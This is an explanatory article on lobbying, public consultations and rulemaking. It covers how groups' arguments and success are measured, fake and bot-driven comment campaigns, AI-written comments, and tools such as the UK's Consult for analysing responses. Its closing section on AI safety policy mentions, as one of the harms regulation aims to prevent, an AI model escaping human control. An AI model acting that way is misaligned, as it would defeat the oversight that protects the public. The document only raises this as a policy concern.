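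The arguments a group's allies use may matter more than the group's own. Junk and Rasmussen (2018), in *Framing and lobbying success*, coded newspaper articles on 50 issues in Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, covering more than 600 organisations. They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "camp". An organisation's own frame did not significantly affect whether it got its way, but its camp's frame did. The predicted chance of success rose from 26% in the least united camps to 65% in the most united. It rose from 41% to 63% when the camp's main frame also came to dominate the debate.

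A camp can include both businesses and their critics. In the invented example, the insurers and the victims' charity both want the liability rule, so the finding suggests that they would do better by agreeing on one argument. The charity might then have to argue for legal certainty, which is not its purpose. The finding does not prove that unity causes success, because groups with an obviously strong case may find it easier to agree on what to say and would have won anyway. Newspapers also cover issues that already interest the public, whereas many consultations get no coverage.

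Individual groups rarely change what a whole debate is about. Baumgartner and Mahoney describe a study of 98 randomly chosen policy issues in Washington, with interviews of more than 300 advocates, in which most issues kept the same definition. Specialists already know the arguments in their field and quickly answer anyone who tries a new one. Large changes do happen, though. The American death penalty debate, for instance, moved from whether execution is moral to whether courts convict innocent people, and the number of death sentences changed with it. That shift took many years and depended on new evidence, including DNA tests.

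Spangher and colleagues studied whether commenters' words reached the final text of US rules. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. The researchers also used software to match comments to provisions that agencies later added or rewrote. Added provisions used the matched comment's wording in 26% of cases and made the same point in other words in 32%. For rewritten provisions, the figures were 11% and 12%. Human reviewers checked a sample of the cases labelled as direct use of a commenter's wording and confirmed 80% of them.

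These rates are high because they cover only comments on text that changed. The researchers extracted 13.6 million claims from comments and found fewer than 500,000 links between claims and final rules. The rates also combine every kind of argument, so they do not show whether officials adopt wording about costs more readily than wording about safety.

AI tools may soon influence which arguments reach officials, as at least seven US federal agencies report using them to help analyse comments. Spangher and colleagues had several language models write comments on proposed rules. In those by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, 60% of claims were about procedure, compared with 16% in human comments, and under 1% were arguments from personal experience, compared with 6%. The researchers warn that a model with these tendencies would summarise public comments the way a lawyer would. They tested how models write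 comments, not how they summarise them, so this remains a hypothesis. Agencies could check it easily by comparing an AI summary with a sample of the comments.

### Persuasion or prior agreement

If officials and a lobbyist frame an issue in the same way, the lobbyist may have persuaded the officials, they may have agreed all along, or the lobbyist may have adopted the officials' framing after reading the Commission's papers and learning which words work. The match that Boräng and Naurin measured is consistent with all three.

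Researchers mainly separate these explanations by looking at the order of events. In the invented example, the draft already had five paragraphs on costs, so the five in the final version are not evidence that the start-ups had influence. The two extra paragraphs on legal certainty are better evidence, because they appeared after the insurers wrote. Wording in a provision that an agency added after a consultation is good evidence for the same reason. But the draft may reflect earlier meetings. If the start-ups met officials a year before the consultation, comparing the two texts would miss any influence they had then.

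In *Information or Context*, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall consider two explanations for why Commission proposals are closer to some lobbyists' positions than to others'. Those lobbyists may supply useful information, or they may belong to the same policy community as the officials, the circle of people who regularly work together on a subject. The researchers argue that each factor strengthens the other, so information narrows the gap most when the official and the lobbyist already belong to the same community. A newcomer with equally good data would then have less effect. This makes persuasion and prior agreement hard to separate even in principle, because officials find information more convincing when it comes from people who share their assumptions.

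Documents can show when an argument first appeared, and officials can explain in interviews whether they had already thought of it. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2010), in *Framing Policy Debates in the European Union*, planned to analyse the frames in 120 EU debates by computer while colleagues interviewed people involved in them. But officials have an interest in claiming that they reached their decisions independently, so their answers need checking against the dates of the documents.

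### Arguments that return with every technology

The same few frames recur in the consultations on vehicles, personal data and AI, and business is not the only group to use them.

| Frame | Typical business argument | Use by others |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation against protection | Strict rules delay useful products | Disability advisers wanted small firms to be free to adapt vehicles |
| International harmonisation | One design should satisfy many countries | British officials kept their vehicle safety standard in line with the draft UN regulation |
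| Proportionality | Only high-risk uses should carry heavy duties | Civil society groups asked for more levels of risk, with bans on some uses |
| Technical feasibility | Nobody can meet or measure the requirement | Disabled people's advocates doubted that vehicles would recognise wheelchairs |

Contrasting innovation with protection is misleading when a product protects people. On self-driving vehicles, accident victims' lawyers argued for innovation and many insurers argued for protection, so a respondent's position does not show whether it sells the product.

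Harmonisation is the argument that companies make most consistently and campaigners make least, but it can support looser or stricter rules, depending on which foreign rule a government copies. A privacy group in a country with weak privacy law, for example, could use it to ask for rules that match the GDPR.

Proportionality is the most flexible of the four arguments, because almost everyone agrees that duties should match the risk but people disagree about how large the risk is. In the consultations on the AI Act, companies used the argument to ask for lighter duties and civil society groups used it to ask for heavier ones, so an official who adopts the principle has not yet sided with either.

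Claims that a rule is technically infeasible are the hardest for officials to assess, since the company making the claim often has the only data. The lobbyist who pretended to be helpless was relying on this. But outsiders have used the argument successfully when they could judge from experience, as British respondents did when they argued against making private owners responsible for driverless vehicles. Competitors can also help officials test such a claim. For example, Mobileye agreed with Cycling UK that a self-driving car should get out of the traffic before stopping, which suggests that the requirement was feasible.

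## Do the groups that take part get the rules they want?

Officials can adopt a group's argument and still refuse its demand, so researchers measure a group's success by comparing its position with the final text. Several American studies have found that business does better than other groups, while a large study of European laws found that it does worse. These findings conflict partly because researchers measured success from different starting points.

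### Scoring success from 0 to 100

To calculate preference attainment, researchers first put every group's position on one scale. Suppose a government plans a law that would make manufacturers report accidents involving their products. A position of 0 means no duty to report, and 100 means the strictest duty anyone has asked for. No such law exists yet, so the outcome is 0 if the plan fails. A manufacturers' association wants 20, a consumer group wants 90, and the final law is at 50.

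*Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) measures success relative to the "reversion point", which is where policy would end up if lawmakers failed to agree. A group's score is the distance from its ideal policy to the reversion point minus the distance from its ideal to the outcome. The manufacturers' ideal is 20 points from the reversion point and 30 from the final law, so they score −10. The consumer group's ideal is 90 points from the reversion point and 40 from the law, so it scores 50. If the score were based only on distance from the outcome, the manufacturers would seem to have done better, because they are closer to the final law.

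| Group | Position | Distance from no law (0) | Distance from final law (50) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 20 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Consumer group | 90 | 90 | 40 | +50 |

The main flaw is that the score doesn't account for why the law ended up at 50. If ministers had chosen that level before anyone wrote to them, the consumer group would score +50 by luck. The score can also miss influence. If ministers had intended 80 and the manufacturers' association persuaded them to lower it to 50, the association would still score −10.

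The score is also accurate only if groups ask for what they really want. A reader with lobbying experience commented on a blog summary by Dür and colleagues that businesses treat lobbying as a negotiation and ask for more than they expect to get. If the manufacturers really wanted 40 and asked for 20 as an opening bid, their true score is +30.

### Seventy proposals in Brussels

Dür and colleagues interviewed the officials responsible for 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010, covering 112 disputed issues. For each issue, the official put the two most opposed groups at 0 and 100, then placed the other groups, the final law and the outcome if no law passed on the same scale. This produced 1,043 positions, 651 of them held by business. Because officials can misremember, the researchers checked 251 positions against what the groups had written in public consultations,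 and the two sources agreed closely.

On tyre noise, for example, tyre and car makers wanted to keep the existing limits, which were also the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres. The law set limits of 70 to 74 decibels, depending on tyre width, and the official placed this outcome at 75 on the scale. The makers therefore scored −75 and the environmental groups +75.

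The table gives average scores for business and for advocacy groups, which Dür and colleagues call citizen groups.

| Issues | Business | Advocacy groups |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| Little conflict between groups | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Much conflict between groups | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Parliament gives only an opinion | 23.6 | 14.1 |
| Parliament decides with the Council | −2.6 | 30.8 |

If a gain of more than five points counts as a win, advocacy groups won in 65% of cases and lost in 12%, while business won in 39% and lost in 44%. Two earlier EU studies, by Mahoney and by Klüver, had concluded that the type of group made no difference.

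Business looks unsuccessful partly because it was usually defending the status quo. By then the single market was largely complete, and much of the Commission's new legislation protected consumers, workers or the environment at some cost to firms. Most Commission proposals become law, and only eight of the 125 made in 2008 had failed when the researchers checked. In 36% of cases, business wanted exactly what would have happened without a new law. A group that wants this can't gain from any law, so its best possible score is 0.

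This ceiling does not explain the whole gap, because business still did worse when the researchers left out every group that wanted the reversion point. Prior agreement between advocacy groups and the EU institutions does not explain it all either. Business scored about 19 points lower than advocacy groups even after Dür and colleagues controlled for how far each group's position was from those of the Commission, the Parliament and the majority of member states. The officials also gave both types of group a median rating of "high" for technical knowledge, which counts against the view that officials listen to business because only business understands the subject.

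However, the choice of laws probably made advocacy groups look more successful. Nearly all of the 70 proposals had appeared in at least two of five major newspapers, and business did better on issues with little conflict, which the press is less likely to cover. On the 39 issues where no advocacy group lobbied, business averaged 7.7. The data also leave out laws that the Commission never proposed, so they would miss companies' greatest success, persuading it to drop a plan. Dür and colleagues concede that business can be quite successful at shaping the Commission's plans early on. But business often strongly opposed the proposals in their data, which suggests to them that other interests might also heavily influence what the Commission proposes.

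Their reasoning also implies that business and advocacy groups swap positions when the Commission proposes to loosen rules, as it did with the Digital Omnibus. Business then wants the change, and advocacy groups defend the existing law. Because Commission proposals usually succeed, companies should then have the advantage, so the results for 2008 to 2010 are a poor guide to a period of deregulation.

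### Comments on American rules

According to Tran and colleagues, two early American studies, by Marissa Golden in 1998 and David Nixon and colleagues in 2002, also found little evidence that taking part gave industry a disproportionate say.

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, that other commenters did not, and that business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, business sent more than 57% of the comments and public interest groups sent 6%. That is only about 100 comments from public interest groups across all the rules, so the study had little chance of detecting any influence those groups had.

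Later work mostly supports Yackee and Yackee. *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research* (Pierce, 2015) reviews studies of American rulemaking. One of them, by Wendy Wagner and colleagues, covers 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. On average, regulated firms and their representatives sent 81% of the detailed comments. People who wanted stricter rules sent 4% of all comments, and none in most of the rulemakings. Of the changes the agency made in response to comments, 83% weakened the rule.

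The 83% figure is close to industry's 81% share of the detailed comments. An agency that gave every detailed comment equal weight would produce a similar result, so the figures could arise without officials favouring industry.

The 83% also differs from the European scores because it compares the final rule with the agency's proposal, while they compare it with having no new rule. In the accident-reporting example, suppose the government had proposed 70 before settling on 50. Compared with the proposal, the manufacturers score +20 and the consumer group −20, but compared with having no law, the manufacturers lost and the consumer group won. Similarly, the EPA's weakened standards could still have been stricter than whatever applied before. The General Data Protection Regulation also gave business opposite results depending on the starting point.

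The proposal is the better starting point for judging a consultation, since respondents can only affect what happens after they write. But comparing the final rules with the proposal is a poor guide to whether a group is better off, and it misses any concessions officials made before publishing the proposal.

Much of the text also changes for reasons unrelated to the comments. Fan and Yao tracked 12,243 obligations in EPA proposals, such as deadlines and reporting duties. The agency revised 69.0% of those that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. When obligations within the same rulemaking were compared, the difference was too uncertain to rely on, and most of the revisions affected obligations that nobody had commented on. Obligations with at least one opposing comment (62.3%) changed about as often as those with at least one supporting comment (68.3%). A group that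 objected to an obligation therefore had a better than even chance of seeing it change whatever the group wrote, though not necessarily in the way it wanted.

Several studies in the United States have found that larger lobbying coalitions succeed more often. Maraam Dwidar found that agencies respond especially to coalitions that combine different kinds of organisation, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. But in the European data, having more groups on one's side brought no reliable advantage.

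### Why agencies cite comments they reject

American agencies discuss many comments by name when they publish a final rule, but a mention is not a reliable sign of influence. The political scientist Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and tracked changes in their binding text. According to both Tran and colleagues and Fan and Yao, he found that roughly two-thirds of the citations came with no change to that text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

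Love's explanation is that agencies answer a powerful group's objections in writing to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping control of the policy. Their duty to respond to significant comments (Levin 2025, *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*) gives them good reason to do so. Firms are also more likely to challenge an agency in court. According to Pierce, courts always let a regulated firm challenge a rule that costs it money, but often refuse to hear people who would have benefited from a rule that an agency decided not to issue.

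Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research showing that organised interests tend to send massive comments, apparently to "pack the record" for later lawsuits. An agency may therefore write a long reply to a company because it expects the company to sue. A researcher who measured influence by counting citations would count some groups as influential even though they did not get the rules they wanted.

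Pierce thinks the same legal pressure instead pushes agencies to give way, either by changing the rule after a detailed objection or by writing what firms want into the proposal to avoid the objection. Love's finding covers only changes made after the proposal. If Pierce is right about the earlier stage, the citations that led to no change may include objections from firms that had already won their main points.

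Other research also suggests agencies make small concessions more readily than large ones. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests for substantive changes significantly less often. Legal objections received the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy, which fits Love's account.

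Spangher and colleagues matched comments to provisions that agencies had added or rewritten, and found visible signs of commenters' influence in about three cases out of ten. This is close to Love's figure of one-third of citations, although the two measure different things.

Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators in which respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. This suggests that successful comments contain these, and businesses are well placed to supply both.

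### Mass comment campaigns

Some groups instead try to win by submitting large numbers of comments. Susan Webb Yackee (2019) writes in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* that American law gives the public a right to take part in rulemaking but not a right to influence it. According to Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, a proposed rule rarely draws 100,000 comments, although two recent proposals did, one on federal grants and the other on whom the census counts. Marcum and Paine, who have both answered public comments as federal officials, warn that a high total can hide the few comments that would help officials improve the rule.

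Steven Balla and colleagues examined about 1,000 mass comment campaigns on 21 proposed EPA rules to see whether such campaigns work (*Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?*, GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2019). The EPA was more likely to mention detailed comments than form letters. Changes to the final rules, such as a new start date or a different number of regulated entities, also matched the detailed comments better. The researchers concluded that legal duties outweigh political considerations when agencies respond.

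Judge-Lord, in *Policy Influence*, objects that this comparison treats one organisation as two rivals. At the Sierra Club, an environmental group, lawyers write long technical comments and a digital team collects signatures, both for the same result. If the signatures made officials take the lawyers' comment more seriously, Balla and colleagues would have credited the lawyers alone.

Judge-Lord coded by hand whether whole coalitions got the outcomes they wanted in a random sample of rules, and found little evidence that campaigns directly made them more successful. But if groups mostly campaign when they expect to lose, a real benefit might not show up in the averages.

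Campaigns may still work indirectly through Congress. Judge-Lord found that members of Congress are more likely to get involved in a rulemaking when advocacy groups run a campaign, and that coalitions with more members of Congress behind them win more often. But members disproportionately side with business-led coalitions, while public interest coalitions run most of the campaigns. An advocacy group that draws Congress into a dispute may therefore help its opponents.

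Political rank may not count for much on its own either. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission on rules proposed between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to other members, but it was more responsive to better comments. The study covers one agency, and others may be more sensitive to the people who control their budgets.

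### Meetings and other channels

Groups can reach officials through private meetings as well as written comments. Regulated firms use both more than other groups do, according to Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*.

The meetings matter because many take place before a proposal exists. Pierce explains that an American court may strike down a final rule if the published proposal did not adequately foreshadow it, so agencies try to settle the main questions first. The period before publication lasts about twice as long as the period after it. EPA officials held an average of 178 meetings per rule before publishing proposals for the 90 air pollution rules. Firms had 170 times more meetings than the people who stood to benefit, which implies that the beneficiaries had about one per rule. In more than half of the rulemakings, only firms and their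 representatives met officials.

Lobbyists get another chance to influence significant rules after the comment period closes, when a White House office reviews them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. They found that a rule was more likely to change if only business groups lobbied, but found no such effect for public interest groups. Yackee reports that between 2005 and 2011 the text of rules that attracted lobbying changed by 18% on average during the final review. Researchers who compare comments with the published rule may credit the comments with some changes that came from private lobbying or the president's staff.

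The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted meetings with the 13 European commissioners involved in the drive to simplify EU law. In 2025, 84% of the meetings were with business groups and 7.8% with civil society organisations, according to a summary by The Good Lobby (2026), another campaign group. Valdis Dombrovskis, one of the commissioners leading the work, met business in 182 of his 184 meetings.

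Business also outnumbers other groups in the Commission's new consultation formats. In "implementation dialogues", where commissioners hear how existing laws work in practice, 71.1% of participants came from business and 11.3% from civil society. In "reality checks", where officials ask practitioners which rules to simplify, the average business share was 79%. Seven of the 22 reality checks included only business, and the Commission's usual transparency rules do not apply to reality checks.

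Meeting counts are good evidence of access. Companies that meet a commissioner 182 times can repeatedly explain what a rule costs them, and a commissioner who rarely meets anyone else may not learn what the rule achieves. Business also had a far larger share of the meetings than its share of registered lobbyists would suggest. Dür and colleagues put the latter at 56% about a decade earlier, excluding professional lobbying firms.

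But a count of meetings doesn't show what anyone said or whether an official later changed a decision. Two companies may argue against each other in their meetings, and a commissioner may call a meeting to deliver unwelcome news. Corporate Europe Observatory looked at commissioners working to reduce burdens on companies, so the business share of meetings across the whole Commission could be lower.

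The Volcker rule, which stops American banks from making certain speculative investments, shows why groups with the most access to regulators may not get the rules they want. Before regulators published the proposal, they held 450 meetings, 93.1% of them with financial institutions or their representatives. Congress had already written the ban into law, so the banks could not use those meetings to remove it. They could still argue about which investments it covered, and this may be worth a great deal to a bank. But the number of meetings does not show whether the regulators agreed.

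## How far can the published records be trusted?

Counts of who responds and scores of who wins both depend on submissions that an agency collected and people or programs sorted. Respondents have given false names or left out who pays them, and sorters have misjudged who wrote a submission or what it argued. Some of these cases damaged the record far more than others.

### False names

The largest known case of fake comments is the 2017 proceeding on repealing the US net neutrality rules for internet providers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments. Nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to the New York Attorney General's investigation (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*). The fake comments supported both sides.

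| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by Broadband for America | More than 8.5 million | For repealing the rules |
| One 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| A group that investigators could not trace | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal |

Anyone who tallied this docket was mostly comparing an industry's contractors with one teenager.

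Broadband for America is a non-profit whose members include AT&T, Comcast and the main trade associations. It spent $4.2 million on the campaign, or about 50 cents for each fake comment. The money went to lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. According to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*, the plan was mainly to recruit people signing up online for rewards such as discounted children's films. The lead generators instead copied names and addresses they already held, and one used data that thieves had stolen and posted online. One comment carried the name of a man who had died seven years earlier.

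Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had direct knowledge of the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken New York law.

American agencies are not supposed to count votes, but the organisers paid for volume so that the comments could be cited in public, whether or not they changed any official's mind. According to internal documents, the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, and one executive wanted him to be able to talk about the number of comments on his side.

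*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, calls the alarm over such cases "over-wrought" and attributes it to a misunderstanding of what notice and comment is for. That is a good answer to people who think the fakes made the repeal invalid, since a million false signatures add no argument. It is less help to researchers, because the fakes would make up about two-fifths of the comments that Spangher and colleagues collected. They grouped near-identical comments before analysing them, which limits the distortion, but a raw count of "individuals" in American rulemaking would be badly wrong.

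### Hidden funding

The broadband campaign also hid the industry's involvement, so its comments looked like a spontaneous public response. A firm can legally do a milder version of this by funding a research centre, an association of start-ups or a citizens' group, which then responds in its own name and appears in the tally as "research" or "non-profit". The funding does not make the group's argument wrong, and the funder may never have seen the response, but a reader who treats it as independent support for the firm's position is counting the firm twice.

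The US Administrative Procedure Act does not require commenters to say who funds them. In the EU, readers can find financial information about many organisations in the Transparency Register, a public database of groups that lobby the EU institutions. However, organisations write their own entries, and a register is little help when money passes through an intermediary.

Tobacco policy offers a stricter model. A World Health Organization treaty obliges the UK to protect health policy from the tobacco industry. When the government consulted in 2023 on smoking and youth vaping, it therefore required every respondent to declare direct or indirect links to the industry. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) records that 307 respondents did so. It reports their views separately, and ministers disregarded those views when deciding the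 policy. Among those who answered the question, 56% of tobacco-linked respondents disagreed with raising the age of sale, compared with 32% of all respondents.

The form had no question about links to the vaping industry, although much of the consultation concerned vapes and several vape retailers responded. A smaller Scottish consultation on single-use vapes in 2024 also required respondents to declare tobacco links. Of its 86 respondents, 11 had direct links and eight had indirect ones, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Responses to Public Consultations in the UK*. Without the question, most readers would probably have missed the indirect links.

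### Wrong or missing labels

Even honest respondents can end up in a misleading category. The British vaping consultation counted 896 organisations and 27,025 individuals. The second figure included people who answered in a professional capacity, so doctors and shopkeepers who sell vapes could be counted alongside worried parents.

Categories also change between consultations. In 2025, for example, British officials gave manufacturers' associations their own row. Some respondents have no category. The European consultation on the AI White Paper had 460 unidentified responses. In the American AI dockets, 2,125 of the short comments that Tran and colleagues left out of their analysis had no recorded commenter type, and almost all of those were form letters.

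Only about 71% of the comments that Spangher and colleagues collected were usable, because some records were unreachable and software could not extract the text of others. The share was above 95% for the agency that asked about open-weight AI models, but 43% for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes much of the federal government's technical guidance on AI.

Researchers who work with millions of comments need a program to label them. Spangher and colleagues had people check 50 labels from each of eleven steps in their process, and 95% were correct. But even a low error rate can greatly inflate the count of a small group. Suppose a docket has 10,000 individuals and 100 firms, and the program mistakes 2% of the individuals for firms. The count of firms would be about 300, three times the true number, even though 98% of the individuals were labeled correctly. Businesses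 are usually the small group in a docket full of private citizens, so this error would exaggerate their presence.

### Bots and AI-written submissions

In October 2026, several headlines said that AI bots had flooded the British vaping consultation, including Bowthorpe (2026), *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*. The story came from a study by the public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore. The health department had received 118,756 responses and classed 90,835 of them as automated.

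According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the study does not identify the technology behind the responses, and a simple script could have produced them without AI. They contained only multiple-choice answers, and all but two covered just three questions. Nobody knows who sent them, although Maani and Gilmore think their scale and consistency suggest a coordinated campaign.

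The bots would have reversed the result. With them included, 81.3% of respondents appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes, but once the department removed them, 79.6% were in favour. The ban went ahead. The department caught the bots because they were crude. They did not follow the path that a person filling in the form would take, and many came from a small number of internet addresses.

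Outsiders cannot check the department's classification because it refused to give the researchers the metadata they would have needed. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls the case the first documented one of its kind in public health. Others may have gone unnoticed, since a careful sender would leave fewer traces.

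In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7–5 against rules to phase down sales of gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, which may have affected the decision. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* traces the comments to Matt Klink, a consultant at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. Klink had hired CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Agency staff contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had drafted.

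Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were false, and the agency drew no conclusion about the whole batch. Klink said in a sponsored article that the campaign made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but he had reason to exaggerate there. The gas utility and its allies had also persuaded mayors and other officials to lobby the board. Two members would have had to vote the other way for the rules to pass, and nobody has shown that the emails changed two votes.

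Whether AI wrote the comments is also in dispute. The Los Angeles Times reported, in an investigation republished by Government Technology, that CiviClick's platform had generated them. CiviClick's chief executive says the company did not use AI in this campaign. In March 2026, state legislators asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

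Few studies have measured how common AI-written comments are. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes running 144 comments from two FCC proceedings through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classed 131 as fully human, two as fully AI-generated, and the rest as mixed. In a Brazilian satellite company's filing, for example, the passages on the company's own situation looked human-written, and the more routine proposals looked machine-written.

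Mostly companies and trade groups commented in these technical proceedings, so the result is weak evidence about mass campaigns. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that campaigns on energy projects and environmental rules often use automation and AI, and that some agencies are considering systems to screen out such comments.

I think screening for AI-written text would be a mistake because it would also remove comments from real people. In *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026), participants wrote public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier for people at every level of education, and the comments written with its help were rated more highly, but participants did not understand the policy any better. Officials need to know whether a real person sent a letter. They can no longer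 treat fluent writing as a sign that the author knows the subject, and they should not treat it as a sign of fraud.

Heavy use of AI would change a docket even if every name were real. When Spangher and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini comment on proposed rules, 86% of its claims recommended modifying the proposal and 5% opposed it, compared with 30% of human claims that were opposed. If people relied on such a model without saying what they wanted, a proposal would look less unpopular than it was. Most of the models tested also agreed least with labour unions, even when the researchers told them to write as particular kinds of commenter. Three-quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims.

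### When officials use AI to read the answers

Governments receive more text than they can read. The UK government holds about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a technical team, built a tool called Consult to sort them. Consult drafts a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes.

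The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested Consult on a consultation about disability benefits. Reviewers checked the themes Consult had assigned to 70,738 responses and left them unchanged in 73% of cases. In a separate sample of 17,000, two people who checked the same response ended up with identical themes 65% of the time.

The evaluation also reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If a reviewer picks themes A and C and Consult picks only A, the score for that response is 0.67. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator concluded that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

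The comparison is weaker than it looks because the reviewers corrected Consult's themes instead of assigning their own. Suppose two reviewers each correct a quarter of Consult's answers, with no overlap. Each agrees with Consult 75% of the time and with the other reviewer only half the time, so Consult has the higher agreement rate even if every correction was right. People also tend to accept an answer already on the screen, and the median review took 19 seconds. A fairer test would have reviewers assign themes before seeing Consult's.

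At first, Consult lost its advantage on responses submitted through a campaign website. It scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who also largely disagreed with each other, with a score of about 0.48 between them. In a second phase, with one reviewer per response, Consult's score rose to 0.86.

Consult is probably good enough to identify the most common arguments. Correcting its themes changed each theme's rank within its question by only half a place on average, and it performed equally well on responses from disabled and non-disabled people. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an archived government page, reports a lower score of 0.76 in an earlier test on a Scottish consultation, where reviewers left 60% of responses unchanged. It also estimates that the tool could be 400 times cheaper than existing methods. A UK government press release said that officials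 would soon use Consult on major consultations without reading every response, though they would still review the themes and search the responses on a dashboard.

The European Commission also says it increasingly uses language models to analyse consultation responses, but it has published less evidence about them. In August 2024, a member of the public wrote to it about the difficulty of analysing free-text answers. The European Commission (2024) replied that it too struggled with staffing and "the sheer volume of data". It said that human analysts checked the models' results and that AI could help to identify malicious campaigns. The letter gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot compare the Commission's methods with Consult.

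Automated reading also creates a new reason to send automated comments. Officials told the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that respondents might game such tools. A campaign could have a language model write ten thousand letters making the same demand in different words. Software that looks for duplicates might miss them, and a tool that counts themes would make the demand look popular.

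### What themes and percentages leave out

A list of common themes is a poor way to find a fact that few responses mention. The Incubator's ranking test ignored themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question, on the grounds that they would hardly affect the overall interpretation. Reviewers added almost three themes for every one they removed, so Consult's usual mistake was to miss a theme. In 4.5% of responses, they found a point that was not on the list of themes.

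The only amendment to the British regulations on driverless taxis, about sharing rescue instructions, came from a point that one of the 169 respondents (0.6%) had made. A tool that sorted the reply under "emergency services" or "data sharing" would have counted it correctly but would not have recorded what it proposed.

Some governments read organisations' answers more closely than citizens' answers. In the vaping consultation, software grouped individuals' written answers by the words they used, and officials then read sample quotations and named the groups. Officials sorted the organisations' answers by hand. Using software was a reasonable way to save time with 27,025 individuals and 27 free-text questions, but it meant that an unusual point was more likely to be recorded if an organisation made it.

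Percentages can leave out the conditions people attach to their answers. In the same consultation, which was about youth vaping, 72% agreed that shops' warning notices would need to change when the new age of sale took effect. Some of them added that they opposed the new age of sale and agreed only that the notices would have to match the law. A minister who quoted the 72% as support for the policy would be wrong about those people. Percentages also don't show which groups are underrepresented. In this consultation, 248 people under 18 responded, about 1% of the individual respondents.

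### Checks for any summary of responses

A reader with an hour to spare can test most summaries:

- Find the number of responses received as well as the number analysed, and the reason for any gap. In the vaping consultation the two figures were 118,756 and 27,921.
- Find out whether respondents, officials or software chose the categories. If the unidentified group is larger than the difference between two others, nobody knows which of those two was bigger.
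- Recalculate the business share without individuals, then look up who funds the non-profits and research bodies that the summary quotes most.
- For each percentage, check how many people answered that question and what exactly it asked. For claims about public opinion, look for a poll with a representative sample.
- If the government has published the submissions, read twenty at random. There is an 88% chance that they will include any given point that one respondent in ten made, so a common objection that the summary omits should turn up. For a point that only 1% made, the chance is 18%, and a keyword search will work better.

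## What do these patterns mean for AI safety policy?

A keyword search finds a rare objection only if somebody submitted it. Some rules aim to prevent severe harm, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Few people outside the companies that build advanced AI know enough to comment on these rules in detail, and the public has little reason to try.

Suppose a testing rule costs five developers €20 million each and has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a million Europeans. On average it saves 100 lives for €100 million, which is cheap by the usual standards of safety regulation. But it lowers the risk of death for each of the EU's 450 million inhabitants by only one in 4.5 million. Few people will write to officials about so small a benefit, which makes this an extreme case of the problem Olson described.

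Developers also hold most of the evidence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. British officials judging self-driving vehicles could at least look at crash records, even if Waymo supplied many of them. There are no such records for a catastrophe that has not happened, so the "one in 10,000" figure in the example would have to come from tests, which developers are best placed to run.

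### Who speaks for safety

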